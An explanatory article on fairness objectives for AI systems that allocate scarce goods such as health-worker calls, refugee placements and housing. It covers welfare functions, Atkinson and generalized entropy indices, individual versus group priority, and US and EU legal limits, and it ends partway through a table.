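# Specifying fairness between groups as an objective for AI systems that allocate resources

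## What is a fairness objective for an allocator?

An allocator is a system that decides how to divide a limited good among people, such as hospital beds, subsidised flats or nurses' working hours. In many current systems, a machine-learning model first predicts how much each person would gain from the good, and a program called an optimiser then searches the possible allocations for the one with the highest score. The rule that produces the score is the allocator's objective. A fairness objective is one whose score depends on how evenly people benefit as well as on their total benefit. Economists have studied such rules for a century, mostly to compare income distributions, and engineers use some of the same formulas to share out network bandwidth.

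Some allocators are used in health outreach. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening after a while, and a live call from a health worker can bring them back, but calls are scarce. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) gives figures of about 200,000 enrolled mothers and 1,000 calls a week. From April 2022 an allocator named SAHELI drew up the weekly call list, and *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 350,000 mothers benefited. SAHELI gives a mother a score of 1 for any week in which she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. It predicts how a call would change her chance of listening in later weeks, and picks the mothers for whom a call looks most valuable in the long run. In a six-week randomised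 trial with 3,000 women in each arm, one version of the system cut the cumulative drop in engagement by 31% compared with women who received no live calls. The objective is a plain sum of the weekly scores, so a week of listening counts the same whether the mother is the poorest woman on the list or the best off.

Refugee agencies face a similar problem when they decide where new arrivals will live. They have piloted two tools, GeoMatch and Annie Moore, in the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands. The tools predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each place, then choose the placements with the best overall outcome (Strasser Ceballos, Novotny and Kern, *Beyond Proxy Variables*, 2025).

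The objective is still under discussion in a third case, housing for homeless people. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) presents an allocator for Los Angeles that maximises the expected number of people who leave homelessness. It puts each person in the queue for the type of help where their predicted benefit most exceeds the benefit lost by denying that help to someone else. When tested on the county's historical records, the policy raised the rate of exit from homelessness by 5.16%, or about 500 more people a year.

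### Objectives, constraints and metrics

Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write the allocator's problem in a general form:

$$\max_{d \in S} \; W\big(u_1(d), \dots, u_n(d)\big)$$

Here d is an allocation, S is the set of allocations that the budget and other rules permit, u_i(d) is a number for how well person i fares under d, and W is the objective. Fairness can go into W or S, or stay outside the formula as a check on the result.

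*Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Two towns have 50 places each. Fifty refugees with good job prospects find work with probability 0.9 in the first town and 0.7 in the second. Fifty others, with poor prospects, find work with probability 0.2 in the first town and 0.1 in the second. Being placed in the first town instead of the second raises the probability of finding work by 0.2 for a refugee with good prospects, but by only 0.1 for one with poor prospects. An allocator that maximises total employment therefore gives all the places in the first town to the refugees with good prospects. On average, 45 of them find work, compared with 5 of the others.

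A constraint removes some allocations from S. Freund and colleagues set a minimum average employment probability for each group and maximise total expected employment subject to those minimums. Suppose the minimum for the refugees with poor prospects is 0.15. The best permitted allocation then places exactly 25 of them in the first town, expected employment falls from 50 to 47.5, and the problem gives no reason to place a twenty-sixth there. On real data from the United States and the Netherlands, such minimums reduced total employment only slightly, by roughly 1% to 5%. Tang and colleagues also use constraints to address race, requiring equal rates of allocation, or equal rates of exit from homelessness, across racial groups.

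Changing the objective, by contrast, alters which of two permitted allocations is better. Suppose the allocator maximises the product of everyone's employment probabilities instead of their sum. This objective doesn't refer to groups, but each time a refugee with poor prospects trades places with one who has good prospects, the product of their two probabilities rises from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The allocator therefore makes all fifty trades, and expected employment drops to 45.

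A metric, by contrast, changes an allocation only if someone acts on it. Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit offers cash and casework to people whom a model identifies as likely to lose their homes. According to California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*, the lab tested the model on 2019 data and found that it missed 56% of the Black people who became homeless, 63% of the white people and 65% of the Hispanic or Latino people. The lab did not adjust the model, reasoning that Black residents have historically faced a greater risk. A similar check led to a change elsewhere in the county. For years caseworkers had ranked homeless people for housing by a survey score from 0 to 17, and researchers then found that white clients tended to score higher than others. The housing authority responded by using the score to decide who is eligible and no longer to rank people,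 as Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) recount in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*.

### Welfare levels, welfare functions and inequality indices

The number u_i is person i's *welfare level*, which stands for how well off the person is or how much the person benefits. Somebody has to decide what it measures, and that decision can create or remove a gap between groups. A committee of the Los Angeles housing authority found that Black clients received permanent supportive housing at equal or higher rates than other groups but returned to homelessness at much higher rates. Black clients are therefore at no disadvantage if the welfare level records whether a person got housing, but at a large one if it records whether the person stayed out of homelessness. A single allocation policy is very unlikely to achieve parity on both measures, so Johnston and colleagues showed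 13 local policymakers one policy for each.

A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns everyone's welfare levels into one score for the allocator to maximise. The sum and the product above are both social welfare functions. An *inequality index* is a number that is zero when all welfare levels are equal and grows as they spread apart. An index by itself does not measure how well off people are, since it is zero both when everyone has 100 and when everyone has 1.

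One small population is enough to show how these measures behave:

| | First person | Second person | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Group B | 1 | 9 | 5 |

The four welfare levels add up to 30, so the overall mean is 7.5.

The usual test of an inequality index is the *transfer principle*, which requires inequality to fall when welfare moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order. The British economist Dalton (1920) set it out for income in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*. Some measures of spread fail this test. If one unit moves from the person at 4 to the person at 1, leaving them at 3 and 2, the mean deviation (the average distance from the mean) stays at 5, because both people are below the mean and their changes cancel. Dalton called the mean deviation a bad measure for this reason. The standard deviation and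 the Gini coefficient, the index most common in official statistics, both pass.

### From the total to the worst off

A single family of social welfare functions covers most of the objectives that designers of allocators consider:

$$W_\varepsilon(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon} \quad (\varepsilon \ge 0,\ \varepsilon \ne 1), \qquad W_1(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log u_i$$

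The *aversion parameter* ε sets how strongly the function favours the worse off. A small gain to a person at welfare level u adds to the score in proportion to 1/u^ε. With ε = 0, a gain counts the same for everyone. With ε = 1, a gain to the person at 4 counts four times as much as an equal gain to the person at 16, and with ε = 2 it counts sixteen times as much. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives the general rule that a better-off person j must lose (u_j/u_i)^ε units to offset one unit gained by person i. The transfer principle follows for every ε above 0, since a unit always adds more to the score when it goes to the worse-off person.

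At ε = 0 the function is the *total*, the objective of SAHELI and of the refugee tools.

The logarithm at ε = 1 is the limit of the rules for other values of ε. Subtracting the constant 1/(1−ε) from each person's term does not change which allocation maximises the sum, and it leaves (u^(1−ε) − 1)/(1−ε). When ε is close to 1, u^(1−ε) is approximately 1 + (1−ε) log u, so the expression approaches log u. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so an allocator that maximises the sum also maximises the product of all welfare levels. This product is called *Nash welfare*, after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to the bargaining problem has the same form. Nash welfare reversed the refugee placements, but a weaker aversion would also have reversed them, because the placements change somewhere between ε = 0.4 and ε = 0.5.

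The scores themselves are hard to read, since a W of 6.36, which is what the four people get at ε = 1, means nothing to anybody. The British economist Anthony Atkinson solved this in 1970 with the *equally distributed equivalent*: the welfare level which, if everyone had it, would score the same as the actual distribution. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, gives the formula, which is a generalised average:

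$$u_e = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

At ε = 1 it becomes the geometric mean. For the four people that is the fourth root of 4 × 16 × 1 × 9 = 576, or 4.90. A population in which everyone had 4.90 would thus score as well as the actual one, although its total would be 19.6 and not 30. The *Atkinson index* is the share of the mean that the function would give up in this way for the sake of equality:

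$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{u_e}{\bar u} = 1 - \frac{4.90}{7.5} = 0.35$$

After the transfer that left the mean deviation at 5, this index falls from 0.35 to 0.28.

As ε grows, the equally distributed equivalent approaches the lowest welfare level. For ε above 1, it lies between that level and that level multiplied by n^(1/(ε−1)), and the multiplier shrinks towards 1 as ε increases. With four people and ε = 11, the multiplier is 1.15, so the score depends almost entirely on the worst-off person. In the limit, the objective is *maximin*, which maximises the lowest welfare level and ignores everyone else's.

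| ε | Objective | Equally distributed equivalent | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Total | 7.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | | 6.25 | 0.17 |
| 1 | Nash welfare | 4.90 | 0.35 |
| 2 | | 2.81 | 0.63 |
| ∞ | Maximin | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The same four people therefore count as perfectly equal or extremely unequal depending on ε. Choosing ε is a moral judgement that the designer has to make and defend.

Atkinson wanted an index that stays the same when everyone's income rises by the same percentage. Among welfare functions that add up one term per person, only the power form above meets this requirement, as Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) explain in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*. Engineers call the same function *alpha-fairness* and write α in place of ε. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) credits it to Atkinson and notes that its maximiser is the fair allocation Mo and Walrand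 defined for network bandwidth. At α = 2, it corresponds to how TCP, the internet's standard transmission protocol, divides capacity.

Every term in the sum rises with the person's welfare, so the best allocation is always Pareto efficient, as *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) points out, meaning that no alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Minimizing an inequality index alone doesn't guarantee this. But the Atkinson index and the mean together rank allocations the same way as the welfare function, because the equally distributed equivalent equals the mean multiplied by one minus the Atkinson index. The allocator can therefore raise its score by increasing the mean or by reducing inequality.

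The other property is a problem because, when ε is 1 or more, a single person at zero welfare lowers the score to its minimum. If welfare counts only what people get from the allocator, and the good is something like a flat or a phone call, most people are at zero whatever the allocator does, so good and bad allocations get the same score. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) avoids this by scoring each person's expected benefit, which is their chance of receiving the good multiplied by its average value to them. Another solution is to include the welfare people already have, as in the example with groups A and B.

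However, none of the functions in the family refer to groups. Suppose the allocator has one more unit of welfare to give, and only the person at 4 in group A or the person at 9 in group B can receive it. For any ε above 0, giving it to the person at 4 scores higher because that person is worse off. But group B has half the average welfare of group A, so a designer who wants to close that gap would choose the person at 9. Some inequality indices can be split into a part between groups and a part within them, which lets a designer state such a preference exactly. The designer must therefore first decide whether to give priority to worse-off people or worse-off groups. The next step is to find out what an optimiser does with the resulting objective, since it will pursue a higher score through any allocation available to it, including ones the designer never thought of.

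## Should priority go to worse-off people or worse-off groups?

*Individual priority* gives extra weight to a person because that person is badly off, whatever their group, so it favours the person at 4 in group A. *Group priority* gives extra weight to a person because their group is badly off, so it favours the person at 9 in group B. For a long time, defenders of the two views rarely argued with each other. Political philosophers compared individuals and asked how evenly a good such as welfare or money was distributed among them. Epidemiologists and sociologists compared groups and asked whether people with a social advantage, such as being rich or white, had more of the good. *Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology* (2014) describes this separation as a "divorce" among egalitarians.

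### Priority for worse-off people

The best-known defence of giving priority to worse-off individuals is Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995). It starts from Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to the suburbs would greatly benefit the healthy child, while moving to the city would give the other child access to treatment that helps a little. In Parfit's figures, the healthy child's well-being is 25 in the suburbs and 20 in the city, and the handicapped child's is 9 and 10. The total is higher in the suburbs, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the handicapped child. Parfit explains this judgement with the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

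Philosophers now call this view *prioritarianism*. It leaves open how much more benefits to worse-off people matter, and the answer in Nagel's case depends on this. Nash welfare is still higher for the suburbs (25 × 9 = 225) than for the city (20 × 10 = 200). With ε = 2, the city scores slightly higher.

Parfit distinguished the Priority View from a belief in equality. People high on a mountain struggle to breathe, and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, on the Priority View, a badly-off person's claim depends on their own level and would be as strong if nobody else were better off. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that things improve in one respect when the better off lose their advantage and nobody gains. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is that this is implausible. The objection doesn't apply to prioritarians, who don't see such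 a loss as an improvement in any respect.

Group priority comes in the same two versions. Someone who objects to the gap between groups A and B must accept that levelling down improves something, since both groups would have a mean of 5 if the person at 16 dropped to 6. Someone else may give extra weight to members of group B because a mean of 5 is low. They would do so even if group A did not exist, so they have no reason to see levelling down as an improvement.

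The formal case for individual priority rests on a handful of requirements. Prioritarians rank allocations by the sum of g(u) over everyone, where g rises with welfare but more and more slowly. The functions in the ε family are examples whenever ε is above 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) lists what such rankings have in common:

- **Pareto:** an allocation is better if somebody gains and nobody loses.
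- **Anonymity:** only the list of welfare levels counts, and not who holds which.
- **Transfer principle:** Dalton's transfers from better-off to worse-off people count as improvements.
- **Separability:** people whom a choice leaves unaffected have no influence on it.
- **Continuity:** very small changes in welfare do not overturn a clear ranking.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler has set out a proof that any ranking with all of these features must be prioritarian. A designer who wants a different kind of ranking therefore has to give up at least one of the features.

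Defenders of group priority give up anonymity. Suppose the person at 4 in group A and the person at 9 in group B swap welfare levels. Group A now has 9 and 16, group B has 1 and 4, and the gap between the group means has doubled from 5 to 10. The list of welfare levels is unchanged, so every anonymous function gives both situations the same score. A prioritarian regards this as impartiality, since nobody's welfare should count for more because of who they are. But if group B is a racial minority, many people would say the situation has become much worse.

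*Social groups and normative individualism* distinguishes the claim that individual people are the ultimate source of all value from the claim that an evaluation may look only at individuals. The first may be true, but the second does not follow from it, because people's group membership may bear on how their lives go or on whether others have treated them fairly. One argument against priority for worse-off groups conflates the two claims by reasoning that groups have no place in the objective because only individuals can suffer or flourish.

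### Priority for worse-off groups

In most societies, gaps between races or between the sexes account for a small part of overall inequality. The economist Ravi Kanbur estimated that the between-group component, which is the inequality that would remain if everyone had their group's mean, is usually under 15% of the total. *The Policy Significance of Inequality Decompositions* (Kanbur 2003) gives four reasons not to infer from this that policy should concentrate on inequality within groups.

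Groups may matter in their own right. Many people hold that an income difference due only to race or sex is abominable, however little it adds to total inequality. People also draw part of their identity from their group, which may be why the ratio between two races' average incomes has more political force than its contribution to an inequality index would suggest.

The development economist Frances Stewart turned this concern into a research programme on *horizontal inequality*, meaning inequality between culturally formed groups. Stewart's *Horizontal Inequalities* argues that groups affect both individual welfare and social stability. *Why Horizontal Inequalities Matter* adds that people care how their own group is faring compared with others, and that gaps between groups can reduce growth and provoke violence. If people feel worse because their group lags behind, their own welfare levels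 should already reflect it, so a prioritarian can accept the point without giving up anonymity. The argument from violence and growth depends on how large a gap the allocator can affect. It has some force for a national housing programme and very little for 1,000 phone calls a week. Only the claim that the gap is unjust supports group priority at any scale.

Kanbur's second reason concerns people who can change group, since a decomposition holds membership fixed. Economists tend to worry less about gaps between regions than between races because people can move out of a poor region but can't change race. Kanbur doubts that the ability to move justifies less concern, because people who move lose a social network that took years to build. Two otherwise identical people could therefore stay in different regions at different levels of welfare, even with no barriers to migration.

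The third reason is sharing within groups. Household surveys record private income fairly well but miss much of what neighbours provide for each other, such as security or help from a temple or mosque. Kanbur suggests that a poor person may prefer an extra dollar to go to a rich member of their own community than to a poor member of another. He had no data to test this, but the effect could be large enough to reverse a decision even under individual priority. If the spare unit goes to the person at 4, the product of the four welfare levels is 5 × 16 × 1 × 9 = 720. If it goes to the person at 9, who passes a seventh of it to the person at 1, the product is about 721. An allocator that maximises Nash welfare would then help the person at 9, even though it gives no weight to groups as such.

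Kanbur's last reason is that the size of a between-group component doesn't show what it would cost to equalise the groups, or what else the money could achieve. Grouping people by ten levels of education produces a larger component than grouping them by sex, but equalising ten groups may also cost more. To choose between policies, a government needs to know how much each reduces inequality per dollar. This matters less for an allocator, which already compares the effects of all the allocations its budget permits and so doesn't need to infer its priorities from the size of a component.

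### Equality of opportunity

Parfit considered only cases in which nobody deserves to be better off than anybody else. The theory of equality of opportunity starts with the question of what people deserve, and it offers the most developed reason for looking at groups. Its supporters, among them the American economist John Roemer, divide the causes of welfare into *circumstances*, which are things beyond a person's control, such as race, sex or parents' education, and *effort*, which covers what the person is responsible for. They argue that society should compensate people for bad circumstances and let differences due to effort stand.

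People who share the same circumstances form a *type*. If groups A and B are types, the difference between their means reflects unequal opportunity, and differences within each group reflect effort. The person at 9 in group B got there despite a worse start, and so has a claim that the person at 4 in group A lacks.

Brunori, Ferreira and Peragine (2021), in *Prioritarianism and Equality of Opportunity*, show where this conflicts with individual priority. Suppose one unit is transferred from the person at 4, who is in the better-off group, to the person at 9, who is in the worse-off group. This violates the transfer principle, because welfare moves from a worse-off person to a better-off one. But it also makes opportunities more equal, because the gap between the group means shrinks from 5 to 4. No objective can satisfy both demands, and the conflict can arise whenever someone in the better-off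 group is worse off than someone in the other.

The paper solves this by narrowing two of the prioritarian requirements. Anonymity now holds among people of the same type and among the types themselves, so only a type's rank matters, not its name. The transfer principle now covers only transfers between types. Any net shift of welfare from a poorer type to a richer one counts as making things worse, whichever individuals give and receive. The paper also replaces separability with a stricter requirement that welfare add up both within types and across them.

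That leaves the question of inequality inside a type. A *strict* opportunity egalitarian ignores it. The welfare function is then a weighted sum, with a higher weight for everyone in the poorer type. With weights of 2 for group B and 1 for group A, the four people score 20 + 2 × 10 = 40, and the transfer from 4 to 9 raises the score to 19 + 2 × 11 = 41. An *inequality-averse* opportunity egalitarian also gives more weight to worse-off people within each type. The positions differ as follows:

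| Transfer of one unit | Prioritarian | Strict opportunity egalitarian | Inequality-averse opportunity egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 16 (A) to 1 (B) | Better | Better | Better |
| From 9 (B) to 1 (B) | Better | No change | Better |
| From 4 (A) to 9 (B) | Worse | Better | Better |

Brunori and colleagues describe this as a compromise, but it is one-sided. To avoid conflict with the new transfer principle, the inequality-averse version must give every member of a poorer group more weight than any member of a richer one. The best-off member of group B therefore always takes priority over the worst-off member of group A, however desperate that person is. Functions with separate aversion parameters for the two kinds of gap can be less extreme.

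Roemer's own approach compares people at the same level of effort. Nobody can observe effort directly, so Roemer uses a person's rank within their type, which here means their group. The people at 4 and 1 rank lower in their groups, so they count as having made the same effort, and so do the people at 16 and 9. One of Roemer's objectives takes the lowest welfare level at each rank and maximises the average of these, here (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A rival rule maximises the mean of the worst-off group, which is also 5. The two rules give different values if the members of group B have 5 each. The worst-off group still has a mean of 5, but the lowest levels at the two ranks are now 4 and 5, which average 4.5. Helping the person at 4 in group A would then raise the value of Roemer's objective but not that of the rival rule.

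Despite these disagreements, no two criteria gave opposite rankings when Brunori and colleagues compared five waves of a South African household survey between 2008 and 2017, using income per head as a proxy for welfare. The criteria differed in how many of the ten pairs of waves they could rank. All prioritarian functions gave the same ranking for eight pairs, and the inequality-averse opportunity-egalitarian criteria that compare types ranked the same eight. Other versions that include a judgment about inequality within groups ranked between seven and nine pairs, while those without one ranked only four.

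This is less reassuring for an allocator than it seems, because worse-off people and worse-off groups gained together, which left little room for the criteria to conflict. Average income in the poorest type, which held more than half of the people, rose by 43% over the period, compared with 3% in the richest. An allocator with a fixed budget often has to choose between two people, and the criteria can conflict directly over that choice.

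Treating every difference within a group as the result of effort is also a problem. If a designer defines groups by race alone, differences caused by illness, poor schooling and bad luck all count as effort. Brunori and colleagues give this as a reason to keep some aversion to inequality within groups. They also note the extreme position that circumstances such as genes and upbringing ultimately explain every difference between people. On that view, aversion to inequality should be the same within groups as between them, which is ordinary prioritarianism. So the case for group priority over individual priority is strongest where people are responsible for much of what separates them from others in their group, which is hard to believe of newly arrived refugees or seriously ill patients.

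### The dispute over health

Health researchers have argued over the same choice for decades. The Black report found that gaps in mortality between social classes in England and Wales grew steadily from 1955 to 1972. Le Grand and Rabin compared individual lifespans over the same period, without regard to class, and concluded that inequality had fallen, according to *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities*.

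Both findings can be true. If two units move from the person with 9 units in group B to the person with 4 in group A, the two end up with 7 and 6. The Atkinson index at ε = 1 falls from 0.35 to 0.32, while the gap between the group means grows from 5 to 7.

The argument resumed when the World Health Organization (WHO) began to rank countries by health inequality. In the late 1990s a WHO initiative had defined equity as smaller disparities between groups. From 1998 to 2003 WHO researchers instead emphasised differences between individuals, according to the *Scoping review of the World Health Organization's underlying equity discourses*. Gakidou, Frenk and Murray, who worked on the new measure, defended it in the *Boston Review*. They proposed to measure how *health expectancy*, the number of years a newborn can expect to live in the equivalent of full health, varies across individuals. They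 argued that grouping people by income before measuring assumes that income is the most important cause. They wanted researchers to measure the whole spread first and then look for its causes, including income.

They also refused to subtract the part that comes from choice or genes. They wrote that few people start smoking with full knowledge of the consequences, and that advances in technology will probably make even genes changeable. Their view is therefore close to the extreme position Brunori and colleagues mention, in which almost nothing counts as a person's own responsibility.

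The WHO's *World Health Report 2000* applied this approach to child survival. In a critique also titled *World Health Report 2000*, Braveman, Starfield and Geiger (2001) replied that the measure obscured equity, which for them concerns the health differences that go along with social disadvantage. Girls in the United States weigh less at birth than boys on average, but nobody considers that unjust. They compared rankings for 44 countries and found that the WHO's measure had a modest negative correlation with standard measures of the gap between rich and poor children. They also objected that a health minister whose country scored badly would not know where to begin, because the measure does not show who is ill.

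Christopher Murray answered for the WHO in a commentary printed with the critique. In the Central African Republic, the risk of a child's death was lower in wealthier households, but it also varied widely among households of similar wealth. Murray argued that a child at high risk because the local immunisation programme is poor and HIV is common would take no comfort in the risk being unrelated to income, class or race. He pointed out that economists measure the whole distribution of income before asking how much of it class or race explains.

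Braveman and colleagues have the stronger argument about ministers, who choose programmes and need to know whom to aim them at. But an AI allocator chooses among individuals and has a prediction for each, so it can find the child in Murray's example without a group label. Braveman and colleagues' point about accountability applies more readily to AI allocators. Nobody can hold a public agency responsible for a racial gap it does not measure, which is a reason to report outcomes by group even where the objective ignores groups. *Inequalities in health* notes that the WHO now recommends such reporting.

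Murray's side also had a measurement problem that every allocator shares. Nobody can observe an individual's risk of death, only whether the person dies. Gakidou and colleagues therefore planned to estimate part of the spread in risk from small groups whose members should have similar health, and they cited a gap of 41.3 years in life expectancy between groups defined by age, sex, race and county in the United States. Predictions of an individual's welfare also come from data on groups. A model gives a refugee a 20% chance of finding work because about 20% of similar past refugees found it. An objective that refers only to individuals therefore still depends on which people the model treats as similar.

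### Which groups count, and who decides?

FEPS's *What horizontal inequalities are and why they matter* points out that most people belong to many groups at once, so the first decision is which categories to use. That choice can change who gets priority. Suppose the people at 4 and 9 are women and those at 16 and 1 are men. Group B is the worse-off group under the original division, but women are worse off under a division by sex, with a mean of 6.5 against 8.5 for men. The man at 1 is the worst off of all, yet he has a claim to priority only if the original division is used.

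Combining the categories to solve this turns group priority into individual priority here, because each of the four resulting groups (women in A, men in A, women in B and men in B) has only one member. In larger populations, the same difficulty arises more gradually as more categories are combined. Finer groups generally raise the measured gap between groups, and their averages become unreliable when each group has few members.

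One test for choosing categories, based on equality of opportunity, is whether membership is unavoidable. Race and parents' education pass this test, but a chosen occupation does not. Place of residence is a harder case, for Kanbur's reasons. Stewart's reasons for caring about groups suggest a different test, since a religious or regional identity may matter politically even if people can leave it. Stewart regards groups as socially constructed, often with fluid membership, but thinks they still matter. The two tests may therefore select different categories.

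Statistical methods can help identify the types. In the South African study, Brunori and colleagues used an algorithm called a regression tree. It split the population by the circumstance most strongly related to income, then repeated the step within each part until no further split was statistically significant or a type would have fallen below 100 people. The tree first separated White and Asian or Indian respondents from African and "Coloured" ones, then divided the second group mainly by their fathers' education and occupation. It did not use mothers' education. This method finds the groups that best predict welfare, but a designer still has to decide which circumstances to include and whether prediction is the right standard.

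Some people make these choices without noticing. If a survey form has four racial categories, an allocator using its data cannot divide people by race any more finely. Missing answers narrow the options further. The South African study had to drop place of birth as a circumstance because more than half of the answers were missing in four of the five waves. Between 14% and 22% of respondents also dropped out from one wave to another, and White, Indian or Asian, and high-income people were more likely to drop out. The study used survey weights to correct for this. An allocator that works from administrative records may have no such correction, and a group whose better-off members are missing from its data will look poorer than it is.

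False answers are a greater danger under group priority, because people can gain by misreporting their group. If the person at 4 in group A falsely registers as a member of group B, that person gains whatever extra weight group B carries. The measured means also move to 16 and about 4.7, so the measured gap grows from 5 to 11.3 although nobody's welfare has changed. An objective that responds to the gap would then favour group B even more. People can also understate their welfare under individual priority, but one false report there does not alter the weight of everyone else in a group.

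### What the law permits

The law limits using group membership to decide who gets resources more tightly than recording it to check the results. In the United States, the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause allows state and local governments to classify people by race only to serve a compelling interest, and only by narrowly tailored means. Courts hold the federal government to the same standard, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 extends it to organisations that receive federal money.

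In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions. It said that outside higher education, its precedents had recognised only two compelling interests that can justify race-based government action: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and avoiding imminent and serious safety risks in prisons. A general difference in welfare between racial groups is not one of them, so an American housing authority that gave Black applicants extra weight because Black residents are worse off on average would very probably lose in court. The test for sex-based preferences is somewhat looser, but a government still needs what the Court, in *United States v. Virginia* (1996), called an "exceedingly persuasive justification". The Fair Housing Act also forbids discrimination by race or sex in most private housing.

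The legal scholar Owen Fiss thought courts should ask whether a practice harms the status of a group, as Young explains in *Status Inequality and Social Groups*. His reading of the Constitution would leave room for rules that favour a disadvantaged group. The Court's 2023 decision rests on the opposite idea, that equal protection belongs to individuals and restricts any racial classification, whichever group it helps.

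US rules on collecting data vary by sector. Federal data standards require homelessness services to record clients' race and ethnicity, which makes checks such as those in Los Angeles possible. Lenders generally may not ask applicants about race or sex, though federal Regulation B makes exceptions for mortgage monitoring and for lenders' tests of their own compliance. Finding a gap may now have fewer legal consequences, because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies that are neutral as written but have unequal effects.

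European Union law is more open to group priority and stricter about data. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 bans discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in areas including work, health care and housing. It also lets member states adopt specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to that origin. A 2004 directive does the same for sex in access to goods and services. The EU's Court of Justice has limited such measures in employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider each candidate individually and could still choose the man. If courts applied this reasoning to an allocator, a fixed bonus for every member of a group would look more like the rule in *Kalanke* than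 the one in *Marschall*.

The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It does not list sex as specially protected data. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added a narrow exception for checking bias. The exception covers providers of high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services. Providers may process data on ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

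A designer who is not allowed to use race in the objective can still give priority to worse-off individuals, which requires no group labels. This will often help a disadvantaged group too. For example, if the spare unit can go to any of the four people, every function with ε above 0 gives it to the person at 1, who belongs to group B.

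## Which inequality measures separate gaps between groups from gaps within them?

A designer who wants to weigh gaps between groups separately from gaps within them needs an index that splits into a part for each. Economists call an index *additively decomposable* if overall inequality is the sum of the between-group component and a *within-group component*, however one divides the population. The within-group component is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group, with weights that depend only on the groups' sizes and means. Few popular indices are additively decomposable, and the Gini coefficient is one of the many that are not.

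### The generalized entropy indices

The main family that passes is the *generalized entropy indices*:

$$GE_c = \frac{1}{n\,c(c-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\left(\frac{u_i}{\mu}\right)^{c} - 1\right]$$

Here μ is the mean welfare level and c is a sensitivity parameter that the user chooses. Lower values of c make the index react more to differences among the worst off, and higher values to differences among the best off. At c = 2 the index is half the squared coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The formula breaks down at c = 0 and c = 1, where its limits take over:

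$$GE_0 = \log \mu - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log u_i, \qquad GE_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i}{\mu}\log\frac{u_i}{\mu}$$

GE₀ is the *mean log deviation*, the log of the mean minus the mean of the logs. GE₁ is the *Theil index*, named after the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil.

The split follows from one step of algebra. A person's welfare relative to the overall mean is their welfare relative to their group's mean, multiplied by the group's mean relative to the overall mean:

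$$\frac{u_i}{\mu} = \frac{u_i}{\mu_g}\cdot\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}$$

Raise both sides to the power c and add them up over the n_g members of group g. The factor μ_g/μ is the same for all of them, so it comes out of the sum. What remains is the sum of (u_i/μ_g)^c, which by the definition of the index inside the group equals n_g + n_g c(c−1)GE_c(g). Adding up over the groups, subtracting n and dividing by n c(c−1) gives

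$$GE_c = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^{c} GE_c(g)}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left[\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^{c} - 1\right]}_{\text{between groups}}$$

The between-group part is the same index applied to a population in which everyone has their group's mean income. In the within-group part, each group's weight is (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^c. In *Inequality decompositions*, Cowell and Fiorio (2011) write this weight as the group's share of the population raised to the power 1−c, multiplied by its share of total income raised to the power c. The weight therefore equals the population share at c = 0 and the income share at c = 1.

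The mean log deviation is the easiest index to calculate by hand. For the people at 4 and 16 in group A it is log 10 − ½ log 64 = 0.223, and for the people at 1 and 9 in group B it is log 5 − ½ log 9 = 0.511. Each group holds half the population, so the within-group component is the average of the two, 0.367. The between-group component is the value the index would have if everyone had their group's mean, which is log 7.5 − ½ log 50 = 0.059. The two components add up to 0.426, the same value the formula gives when applied directly to all four people. About 14% of the inequality is therefore between the groups.

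That share depends on c:

| c | Weight on group A | Weight on group B | Within | Between | Total | Share between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.772 | 0.063 | 0.835 | 7% |
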